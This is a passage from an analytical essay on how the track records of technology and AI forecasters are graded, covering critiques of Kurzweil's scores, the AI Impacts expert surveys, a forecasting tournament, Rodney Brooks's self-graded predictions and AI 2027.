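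Luu's comparison with these successful predictors is weaker than the rest of his audit because, as he acknowledges, he chose them knowing they had done well. He mostly leaves out people who knew their subjects just as well and were wrong. He mentions one, the Microsoft executive Steve Ballmer, who said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Herbert Simon would be another. Few people knew more about AI in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Deep knowledge may well be necessary for good long-range predictions, but Luu's examples can't show how often it is sufficient.

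### What counts as a hit

Luu argues that Karnofsky "rounds up", partly because Karnofsky's hit rates leave out the whole ambiguous group, including near misses, which Luu counts as misses. Arb didn't separate near misses from unclear statements, so under Luu's rule the hit rates for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would lie somewhere between the two percentage columns. This would lower them by at most nine percentage points.

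Luu's other, more serious complaint is that Arb marked many statements right that weren't predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, or a claim that something "may well" happen. He doesn't say how many there were. But if half of each writer's hits were removed and all the misses kept, Clarke would still score about 30%, Asimov 28% and Heinlein 19%. Luu grants that the three would score significantly higher than his futurists even after correcting for the near misses.

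Nobody has graded science fiction writers and professional futurists by the same rule, so the audits don't show that science fiction writers predict better. Arb reported that the predictions it graded were usually very vague and that almost none named a year, a technology and a measurable level. Luu declined to score Naisbitt and Toffler because they were too vague. If he had applied that standard to Clarke, he might have excluded many of the 325 predictions, including both hits and misses.

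Luu also objects to Karnofsky's use of the volunteers' marks for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", partly based on those marks. About 12% of the marks were "true", but Luu says this total is meaningless because the volunteers could skip statements. He prefers to average the marks for each statement, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and round the result. Only 3 of the 105 statements (about 3%) then count as true.

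Skipping made little difference, though. The 34 volunteers gave 86% of the possible marks, and a reader who removed the nine who skipped the most found the same number of true statements. The method of combining the marks matters more. By that reader's count, 3 statements (3%) are true if the average mark has to round to "true", 6 (6%) if the median mark has to be "true", and 14 (13%) if "true" only has to be the most common mark.

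Averaging the grades makes it especially hard for a statement to count as true. If 25 of 29 assessors mark a statement "true" and four mark it "false", the average is 1.55, so the statement doesn't count as true. Those four may have just read a word like "widely" more strictly. It is equally hard for a statement to count as false, and only 32 of the 105 averaged 4.5 or more. The volunteers reached no firm verdict on most statements, and Luu gets 3% by treating everything short of a firm "true" as wrong.

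He also distrusts the volunteers because many of them came from LessWrong, where he has seen people upvote plainly mistaken comments. To catch bad marks, Arb checked its contractors' work and paid $5 for each correction it accepted. A reader defending the volunteers noted that nearly half of them had made their names public, so anyone could look up their writing and judge how well they reason.

Luu criticises futurists for being too certain, but his own rule excludes the statements in which they admitted doubt, so he grades only those where they sounded most sure. Leaving out predictions that something "may" happen is reasonable, since a grader can't mark them right or wrong, but a futurist's score is then a poor measure of how cautious he was overall.

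The dispute extends to present-day forecasts of AI. Luu thinks they mostly use the futurists' methods with probabilities added at the end. He says Ajeya Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy puts the chance of transformative AI at 34% if computing never gets cheaper and 88% if it becomes free. He adds that nobody with deep knowledge of computer chips estimated how much cheaper it would get. One reply was that the price of computing has to fall about ten-million-fold to move the estimate from 34% to 78%, so reasonable disagreement about prices can't drive the result. Another of Karnofsky's readers expected the recent reports to do somewhat worse than the Big Three because their authors want to look respectable. Arb's data collector answered that the Big Three had a huge bias towards being entertaining.

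### Kurzweil's grades side by side

Kurzweil is the only person whom so many graders have marked, so his scores show best how much depends on the rule.

| Grader | Source text | Items | Rule | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 1999 book, for 2009 | 108 | "essentially correct" counts | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | same | 147 | "essentially correct" counts | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | same, random sample | 10 paragraphs | true to some extent, two years' grace | 50% |
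| A reader of Armstrong's sample | same sample | 10 paragraphs | every part must be right | 10–20% |
| Nine volunteers | 1999 book, for 2009 | 172 | "weakly true" counts, two years' grace | 43% |
| The same nine volunteers | same | 172 | only "true" counts | 27% |
| Youtopia volunteers | same | 171 | "weakly true" counts | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 1999 book, for 2019 | 105 | "weakly true" counts | 24% |
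| The same 34 volunteers | same | 105 | only "true" counts | 12% |
| Luu | Wikipedia list, mostly for 2019 | 59 | as written | 7% |

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% are often compared, but they describe different sets of predictions. Kurzweil calculated his figure only for his predictions for 2009. Luu graded the Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86%. About forty of the items on that list are for 2019, and only about fifteen are for 2009.

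The table shows where most of the gap comes from. For the 2009 predictions, replacing Kurzweil with independent graders cuts the hit rate from 86% to 43%, and not counting "weakly true" predictions as hits cuts it to 27%. Under the same strict rule, the 2019 predictions get 12%, which is close to Luu's 7%, or to the 11% he gets by including three borderline items he had left out.

The choice of which predictions to grade can also raise or lower a forecaster's score. Luu notes that the Wikipedia list leaves out some of Kurzweil's failed predictions about life expectancy. But it also leaves out his 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which came true in 1997.

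One item from the list shows how splitting and strict reading can change a score. It predicts that in 2019 monitoring will be everywhere in public places and workplaces, all actions will be permanently recorded, privacy will be a major political issue, and some people will protect themselves with unbreakable codes. Luu graded this as a single claim and marked it wrong, for 0 out of 1, because it was true only of some public spaces in some countries. A lenient grader would split it into four claims and give 3 out of 4. Privacy was certainly a political issue in 2019, many people used strong encryption, and cameras were common enough in many cities for a generous reading of "everywhere". Only the permanent record of all actions clearly fails. A strict grader who splits the item might give 1 out of 4, accepting only the claim about privacy, since nobody can prove that a code is unbreakable.

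The two statements that the 34 volunteers marked highest cover the same subjects as two items that Luu marked wrong. The volunteers' version of the privacy prediction mentioned databases but not monitoring everywhere. Their version of the underclass prediction said only that the underclass would still be an issue, while the Wikipedia item says that its basic needs are met. The graders could have given these different marks while agreeing about the state of the world in 2019.

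Even a strict rule leaves room for judgement. Luu marked the prediction that people could give computers spoken commands in 2009 as right because this was technically possible, though he thought it a "no" in spirit. He marked the prediction that computers would be making their own art and music in every field by 2019 as wrong, calling it arguably true technically but not close in spirit. A grader who consistently followed either the letter or the spirit of the predictions would have changed one of these marks.

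Graders also have to decide how to treat predictions that come true late. Luu says that intelligent machines for screening phone calls definitely weren't in routine use by 2010, but arguably existed by 2022. His rule counts that as a miss, though someone interested in the direction of change might call it a partial success. One of his critics argued that if an unlikely event predicted in 1960 for 2010 happens in 2011, the prediction is technically a miss, but a very different one from a prediction for 1965 that still hasn't come true. A margin proportional to the lead time would account for that difference, but an unlimited margin would make failure impossible. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast implied that life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year by 2011, and by 2016 he had moved the date 18 years, to 2029.

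Easy predictions affect the hit rate most when there are few hits. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that the world economy wouldn't collapse and that cochlear implants would be in wide use. Without those two, the score drops from 4 out of 59 to 2 out of 57, which cuts the hit rate by about half. Luu therefore rejects the defense that 7% is respectable for such bold predictions, because the bold ones weren't among the hits.

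### Predictions without a stated confidence

Luke Muehlhauser looked for systematic evidence on old long-range forecasts. Karnofsky says the main lesson from this search and his own was that futurists' records are hard to judge, partly because futurists seldom said how sure they were. Muehlhauser examined a 2002 paper that judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a famous book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. He took Kahn and Wiener to be 90–95% sure of each forecast, so he concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true.

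Kahn and Wiener's Brier score depends heavily on that reading. If they were 90% sure of forecasts that came true 45% of the time, their average score is 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. If they meant 45%, it is just under 0.25.

A second reason is that nobody recorded at the time how difficult the forecasts were. Muehlhauser's 2019 survey of the subject cited two other studies, which found the forecasts they graded to be 76% and 37% accurate. Karnofsky says such numbers are hard to interpret without a sense of how hard the predictions were. The forecasters who scored 37% may have been the better ones if their questions were harder.

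### Language models as graders

Audits like Arb's take many hours of reading, so a faster method would let researchers grade many more people. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Jonny Spicer (2025) said he was trying to automate parts of Arb's work and asked readers whose predictions he should grade next. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a small pilot he ran for the forecasting organisation Sage. He gave a newspaper article by Asimov to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and told them to extract the predictions about technology and grade them the way Arb had.

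GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with its randomness set to zero. The reasoning model o1 varied less, finding 12 to 17. In the run Spicer considered typical, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had listed, and none that Arb had missed. It graded 7 of those 10 the same way Arb did. Of the four it missed, two were about birth rates, which it may not have classified as technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the Moon, and Spicer suspects the model merged them with similar predictions.

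The agreement is encouraging but uncertain. With seven matches out of ten, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, and only half of Arb's 14 predictions ended up with the same mark. The models tended to mark more harshly than Arb, so Spicer adjusted his instructions several times to bring the marks closer. He didn't test the final version on a fresh article. Arb's marks had been public since 2022, so they may have been in the models' training data. We also don't know how often two people marking the same article separately would agree, which would be the natural standard for a machine.

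According to Arb's report, collecting the texts took five of the project's roughly eight person-weeks, and Spicer didn't try to automate that part. The much stronger models released since his pilot may extract predictions more reliably. He expected about 90% of the marks to match if he gave the model more examples, but a model that learned to copy Arb's marks would also copy the choices that Luu disputes, such as giving credit for "may well".

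## Researchers' and forecasters' dated milestones, checked

Most futurists' predictions are hard to grade because they lack dates or probabilities. AI Impacts asked for both in its surveys of AI researchers. The respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades away, but they also gave dates for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a history essay and playing poker, and many of those dates have now passed.

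### Who answered, and what they dated

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which was sent in May and June 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts put nearly all the same questions to researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 took part. In October 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues and received 2,778 responses.

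Only about 45 people answered in both 2016 and 2022, so comparing the surveys mostly means comparing different people. *Forecasting AI Progress* is an exception. It matched 49 people's 2019 answers with their 2016 answers, but it changed the wording of many questions.

The respondents knew AI well, but few had practice predicting it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the two later surveys and reports that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

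The list had 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022, and 39 in 2023. It included translation, speech, computer games, robotics, mathematics, songwriting and fiction. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person only a few of the tasks. Each task got 24 to 52 answers in 2016 and around 250 in 2023.

### From individual answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each task, such as a 10% chance within three years, 50% within eight and 90% within twenty. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability rises over time. They then averaged the curves. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that person *i* gives to the task being feasible within *t* years, the group's forecast is

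*F*(*t*) = (*F₁*(*t*) + *F₂*(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)) / *n*

and the published date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%.

Averaging people's probabilities can give a different date from taking the middle person's date. Suppose three people give a task a 95%, 40% and 15% chance of being feasible within ten years. The average is 50%, so the group's date is ten years away, but the middle person thinks the task will probably take longer.

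On the real data, the two methods can give dates years apart. In 2016, 13 people estimated when a robot would have an even chance of being able to assemble any LEGO set. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, their answers ranged from 0 to 60 years, with a median of 10, which gives 2026. The averaged curve, which also includes people who answered a different form of the question, reaches 50% after 8.4 years, in 2024.

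### How the 2016 dates turned out

In June 2023, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and marked 11 of the 32 tasks as achieved. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists individual answers for five tasks, and for those his 2016 dates match the median respondent's answer, not the averaged curve. The table shows ten of the 11 achieved tasks with both dates. The last column gives the date Alexander reports from the 2022 survey.

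| Task | Achieved (Alexander) | 2016 date (Alexander) | 2016 date (averaged curve) | 2022 date (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2020 | 2027 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Re-create a filmed scene from a new angle | 2021 | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2022 | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 |
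| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2023 | 2026–27 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 |

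Alexander concluded that the 2016 experts had done astonishingly well. By his count, six milestones came earlier than predicted and six later, so the experts were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. They were clearly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that a machine would beat the best humans by then. He was especially impressed that they seemed to have dated the history essay milestone exactly.

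In the averaged curves, however, the experts expected most of the successes too late. Nine of the ten tasks in the table were achieved before the averaged date, and the tenth in the same year. The essay task, predicted for 2026, was achieved three years early. Only four tasks were overdue in June 2023: Angry Birds, folding laundry, beating the best StarCraft players, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

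Alexander's counts are also uncertain. He counts six late milestones, but his table seems to contain at least seven. He marks re-creating a scene and transcribing speech as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey, but as not achieved when he grades the 2022 one. If neither had been achieved, only four milestones would have arrived early by his dates, and the 2016 experts would look too optimistic.

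Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The experts would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. He judged that they had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened.

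Much of that success comes from predicting the total number of achieved tasks correctly. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. If Levermore's score covers all 32 tasks, the experts were far better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones.

### Tasks that nobody can mark

The 2023 survey defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. This sensibly separates technology from business plans, but it makes the answers hard to grade. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, though it may have become so a year or more earlier. A task that nobody has demonstrated may also be feasible, because perhaps no well-funded lab has tried it, or a lab has done it in private. Alexander marked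 playing Angry Birds better than anyone else as "not achieved", but this may reflect a lack of interest, since few companies would gain much from a machine that could do it.

Some tasks have further conditions that no standard test measures. A telephone banking system must annoy customers no more than human operators do. A novel must be good enough to make the *New York Times* best-seller list, but making the list also depends on marketing and on whether readers know that a machine wrote the book. Poker needed a judgement too, even though the World Series has a clear winner. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series champion, at Texas hold 'em, but it didn't enter the tournament. Alexander's three judges agreed that beating them was enough.

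Tasks with an outside examiner are the easiest to grade. The Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, has fixed problems and published scores, so a grader could compare a machine's score with the best human scores. The 2016 respondents put this milestone at about 2050.

### Simple Python code, step by step

The programming task shows how much a grade can depend on the wording. The system has to write concise, efficient, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard sorting method. It gets only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists at different stages of a quicksort.

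In 2016, 36 experts forecast when AI would be able to do this task. Their averaged curve reaches 50% probability after 8.2 years, in 2024, while Alexander gives their median as 2026. He says a machine achieved the task in 2021, which makes the forecast three years too late by the curve, or five by the median he gives. The error may be a year larger under the survey's definition of "feasible", since a lab that demonstrated the skill in 2021 could perhaps have built the system in 2020 if it had tried.

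The people surveyed in the summer of 2022 had less excuse, because by Alexander's account their median forecast was 2025 for something that had already happened in 2021. Grace and her co-authors asked about the same task again in 2023, since they kept every old item whether or not they thought a machine had achieved it. Respondents who named a year predicted a wait about two and a half years shorter than in 2022, though that difference could be due to chance.

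On a strict reading, though, the task may not have been achieved in 2021. Writing quicksort when asked for it by name is much easier for a model than working out the method from some half-sorted lists. A respondent who knew that models could do the first might reasonably have doubted that they could do the second. To settle the question, a grader would need a fixed set of algorithms, a limit on the number of attempts and a rule for what counts as concise. The survey has none of these, so the 2021 date is a reasonable judgement by Alexander and his judges rather than the result of applying a stated rule.

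### Why the 2022 respondents did worse

Alexander judged that nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 experts expected, and that none arrived on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some of these tasks had been achieved before the survey began, which may have confused respondents, since asking when something will happen implies that it hasn't happened yet.

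Alexander checked this using ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. His judges decided that it met five of the milestones. The questions about those five could not have misled anyone, but the experts had still expected the milestones to take four to ten years.

The 2022 experts predicted the order in which machines would achieve the tasks hardly better than the dates. Alexander puts the correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and those machines achieved at only 0.1 to 0.2. The experts again expected Angry Birds to come first.

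He suspects that respondents pick a number of years to express how hard a task sounds, about three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and 50 for a hard one, whatever year they are asked. His comparison of the two surveys partly supports this. The surveys were six years apart, and the median predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had given the same waits again, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. Several tasks that sounded medium-hard in 2016 did take about six years, so respondents to the first survey may have been partly lucky.

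Forecasts for a few of the hardest tasks moved the other way. By Alexander's dates, the 2022 respondents expected machines to match the best Putnam competitors 24 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, and to prove publishable theorems 29 years earlier. People were apparently responding to some evidence, but they didn't bring their dates for the medium-hard tasks forward nearly enough.

### Two wordings, two dates

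AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. Both questions are about the same belief, so someone who would answer 2040 for a 50% chance should also say there is a 50% chance that the task will be feasible by 2040.

In 2023, the half of respondents asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and her co-authors had assigned the forms at random, so differences between the people can't easily explain a gap that large. Asking for probabilities has produced later dates in every survey, possibly because offering 50 years as an option makes distant dates seem more normal. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the published forecast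 of 24 years gives them equal weight.

A second difference in wording, between tasks and occupations, matters even more. HLMI is about every *task*, but AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", which requires that for every *occupation*, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the years in which the forecast probability of each reaches 50%.

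| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But respondents predicted that full automation would come about seventy to a hundred years after HLMI.

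The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) offers several explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before answering the other question, people had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated and name a job that machines would take over last, which may have made automation seem harder. They may also have considered when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them not to, or given more weight to physical work. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

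The gap between the two forecasts makes any future grade doubtful. If machines met both definitions in 2080, the same 2023 survey would have been 33 years too early on HLMI and 36 years too late on full automation.

This also complicates the claim that AI is always about twenty years away. Researchers surveyed in 2023 put it 17, 24, 34 or 93 years away, depending on how the question was asked and which definition was used. The 24-year figure is between 15 and 25 years only because AI Impacts averaged a group that gave a shorter time and a group that gave a longer one. Comparisons between surveys are safer, since the wording stayed nearly the same. Even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates was probably real.

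### What the 2022 tournament's forecasters expected

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity, described in its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, people with proven forecasting skill. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

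Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes. Three of the four questions concern scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

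| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four surprises are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because all of them depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four. If they always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, so the forecasts were far off even on that assumption.

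The Olympiad result also suggests that respondents to the 2016 survey were much too late in their date for the Putnam, since it came about 25 years before that date. But the Olympiad is for school students, so gold there doesn't prove that a machine could match the best Putnam entrants.

The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did. The experts were further off than the superforecasters in both cases.

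The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. People who choose to work on a technology may expect more of it. If so, the AI experts' better results are weaker evidence of superior knowledge than they seem. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

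Results from Metaculus suggest that forecasts about AI are useful, but less so than forecasts on other topics. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. In both groups, the site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, but the improvement on AI questions was about 70% as large. The AI questions may just have been harder.

### From milestones to the date of human-level AI

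Simon and other early researchers expected human-level AI too soon, while the 2022 survey respondents and tournament forecasters mostly erred by expecting progress too late. Part of this contrast is automatic, since predictions of human-level AI can so far fail only by being too early. But the early researchers were also too optimistic about chess, where the milestone has since been reached. Simon predicted that a computer would become chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. The typical error therefore seems to have changed direction, at least for tasks done with text or mathematics.

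The date for human-level AI can't reliably be corrected in the same way. Dividing the 2016 respondents' 45-year wait for HLMI by 1.5 would shorten it to 30 years and move the date from 2061 to 2046. But Levermore found that applying the same correction to their waits for the milestones would have made their score worse. The 2022 respondents needed a much larger correction for language tasks and none for those that were still unachieved when Alexander graded them, so no single factor fits both groups.

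HLMI also depends on the hardest tasks instead of the typical one. If *T₁* to *Tₙ* are the dates on which machines master each human task, HLMI arrives at

*T* = max(*T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ*)

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master three tasks, one each in 2026, 2030 and 2060, and it masters the first two five years early. The expected date for mastering all three is still 2060, unless the early successes are evidence that the third will come sooner too.

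The value of milestones depends mainly on whether progress on one predicts progress on others, and the evidence is mixed. ChatGPT met five milestones at once, so progress on one language task is strong evidence of progress on others, but it was much weaker evidence that robots would soon fold laundry. The 2016 respondents placed mathematics among the last tasks AI would master, and the Olympiad result suggests that at least some of their most distant dates were also too late. That is better evidence for an earlier arrival of AI than another success on a task everyone considered easy.

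Researchers don't seem to derive their date for HLMI from their dates for individual tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their dates for the 32 tasks included in both moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Their date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Perhaps ChatGPT changed their view of what would follow the listed tasks, or perhaps they answered the HLMI question from a general impression.

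A rough calculation shows how much a surprising benchmark result should change a forecast if it changes only how much one trusts each group of forecasters. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so someone who trusted the two groups equally would have said 5%. The experts had given the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had, so after it happened this person should trust the experts 3.7 times as much as the superforecasters, which raises the forecast to only about 7%. The increase would be larger if the members of each group also revised their own estimates, as they probably should, and smaller if the experts were merely optimistic.

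Even this calculation assumes that people who do well on short-term questions deserve more trust on distant ones. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. The accurate forecasters had no shared long-term view that others could adopt. Benchmark errors are therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims that human-level AI must be far away, and some reason to expect it sooner, but they aren't enough to set a new date.

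## Forecasters who grade themselves: Rodney Brooks and AI 2027

Survey and tournament participants left the grading to others, but Rodney Brooks and the AI Futures Project have published dated predictions and graded their own results in public. They have opposite expectations. Brooks, the roboticist who preserved the story of Maes's chart, believes that people expect new technologies much too soon. The AI Futures Project, a group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks AI could far surpass human abilities within a few years.

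### Brooks's three kinds of date

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published tables of predictions about new kinds of cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He gave events an earliest date ("no earlier than 2028"), a latest date ("by 2031"), or both, or marked them "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

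In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), Brooks explains that he colours a date green if it was entirely accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. At that point he had 14 greens, one red and his first blue. In his latest marking, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), from July 2026, he judged seven more dates early and left 19 open. He has now judged 34 of the 53 dates in his tables.

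| Kind of date | Judged | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier than | 24 | 12 |
| By | 8 | 2 |
| Not in my lifetime | 1 | 5 |
| A year with no label | 1 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 19 |

Most of the dates Brooks has judged are "no earlier than" dates, which he marks green (correct) if the event hasn't happened by then. He was right that no profitable car park where cars park themselves would open before 2023, but "no earlier than 2050" would so far have earned the same mark. Six of the seven dates he judged in July are of this kind, including his prediction that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. People had called him a pessimist for that prediction, but electric cars' share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

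The seventh was that space companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies has paused its flights for two years, and the other is still building new vehicles. Brooks introduces this as one of two cases where events guarantee that he was correct, but he later admits that he was too optimistic, so by his own rule the prediction should be blue.

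Brooks sometimes marks down a prediction that was technically right. He had predicted that no motorway lane reserved for driverless cars would open before 2021, and none did. A year later he changed the mark to "too optimistic", because nobody seemed to be working on one.

Brooks also has a record of what other people expected at the time, which Kurzweil's graders lacked. In 2017 he collected 20 predictions that company executives had made about self-driving cars, and 18 had come due by the end of 2025. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none has come true, even late. These failures are better evidence for his scepticism than his green marks are. But he chose the executives, and he judges their predictions by his own strict definition of a self-driving car.

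### The "next big thing" and the driverless taxi

Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. In January 2024 he marked this prediction correct, because large language models had become the next big thing in 2023 and the key paper behind them was published in 2017. He has since said that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

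A grader who dated the event to ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would mark Brooks wrong by about a month. The words "beyond deep learning" are a bigger problem because, as Brooks explains, language models are built on the same kind of networks, with many more layers. On a strict reading, the next big thing hasn't arrived, and the prediction stays open until the end of 2027. Reasonable graders could therefore mark it right, too pessimistic or pending.

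Outside readers mostly dispute Brooks's marks for driverless taxis. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he granted that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. He didn't concede the prediction, because remote staff help the cars out of situations they can't handle. He calls predictions like this one "hemming and hawing" cases and says he wants to claim accuracy for them.

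In an online discussion, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo's cars in California drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Another replied that this figure leaves out remote help, because a disengagement means returning the car fully to manual control. In a discussion a year earlier, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a reader complained that Brooks's standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Someone else suggested that a credible scorecard belongs on a third-party site such as Metaculus.

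Brooks can answer part of the charge, because he didn't invent the condition about remote operation after Waymo succeeded. In January 2019 he wrote that a truly driverless service would have no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". But by his own account, Waymo's remote staff don't drive the cars. They give instructions, such as telling a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. His better argument is that the original wording requires arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. He reports that Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house.

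In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the rule about remote help for a different prediction, that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. The change didn't put that prediction at risk, since Waymo was aiming for only ten cities that year. If he also relaxed the rule for the 2032 prediction, only the argument about pick-up points would keep him from having to mark it red.

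### What AI 2027 predicted

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the following few years. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival and concentrates on building AI that speeds up AI research. During the story's 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The scenario includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and computing power, which make it much easier to grade than most stories about the future.

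The authors never expected all of AI 2027 to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, even though vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If a scenario made 15 independent predictions with a 90% chance each, the chance of all of them coming true would be only about 21%. AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but even the announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

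### How the pace of progress works

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, didn't mark the numerical predictions right or wrong. They estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means that reality is keeping up, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. One way to calculate this is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

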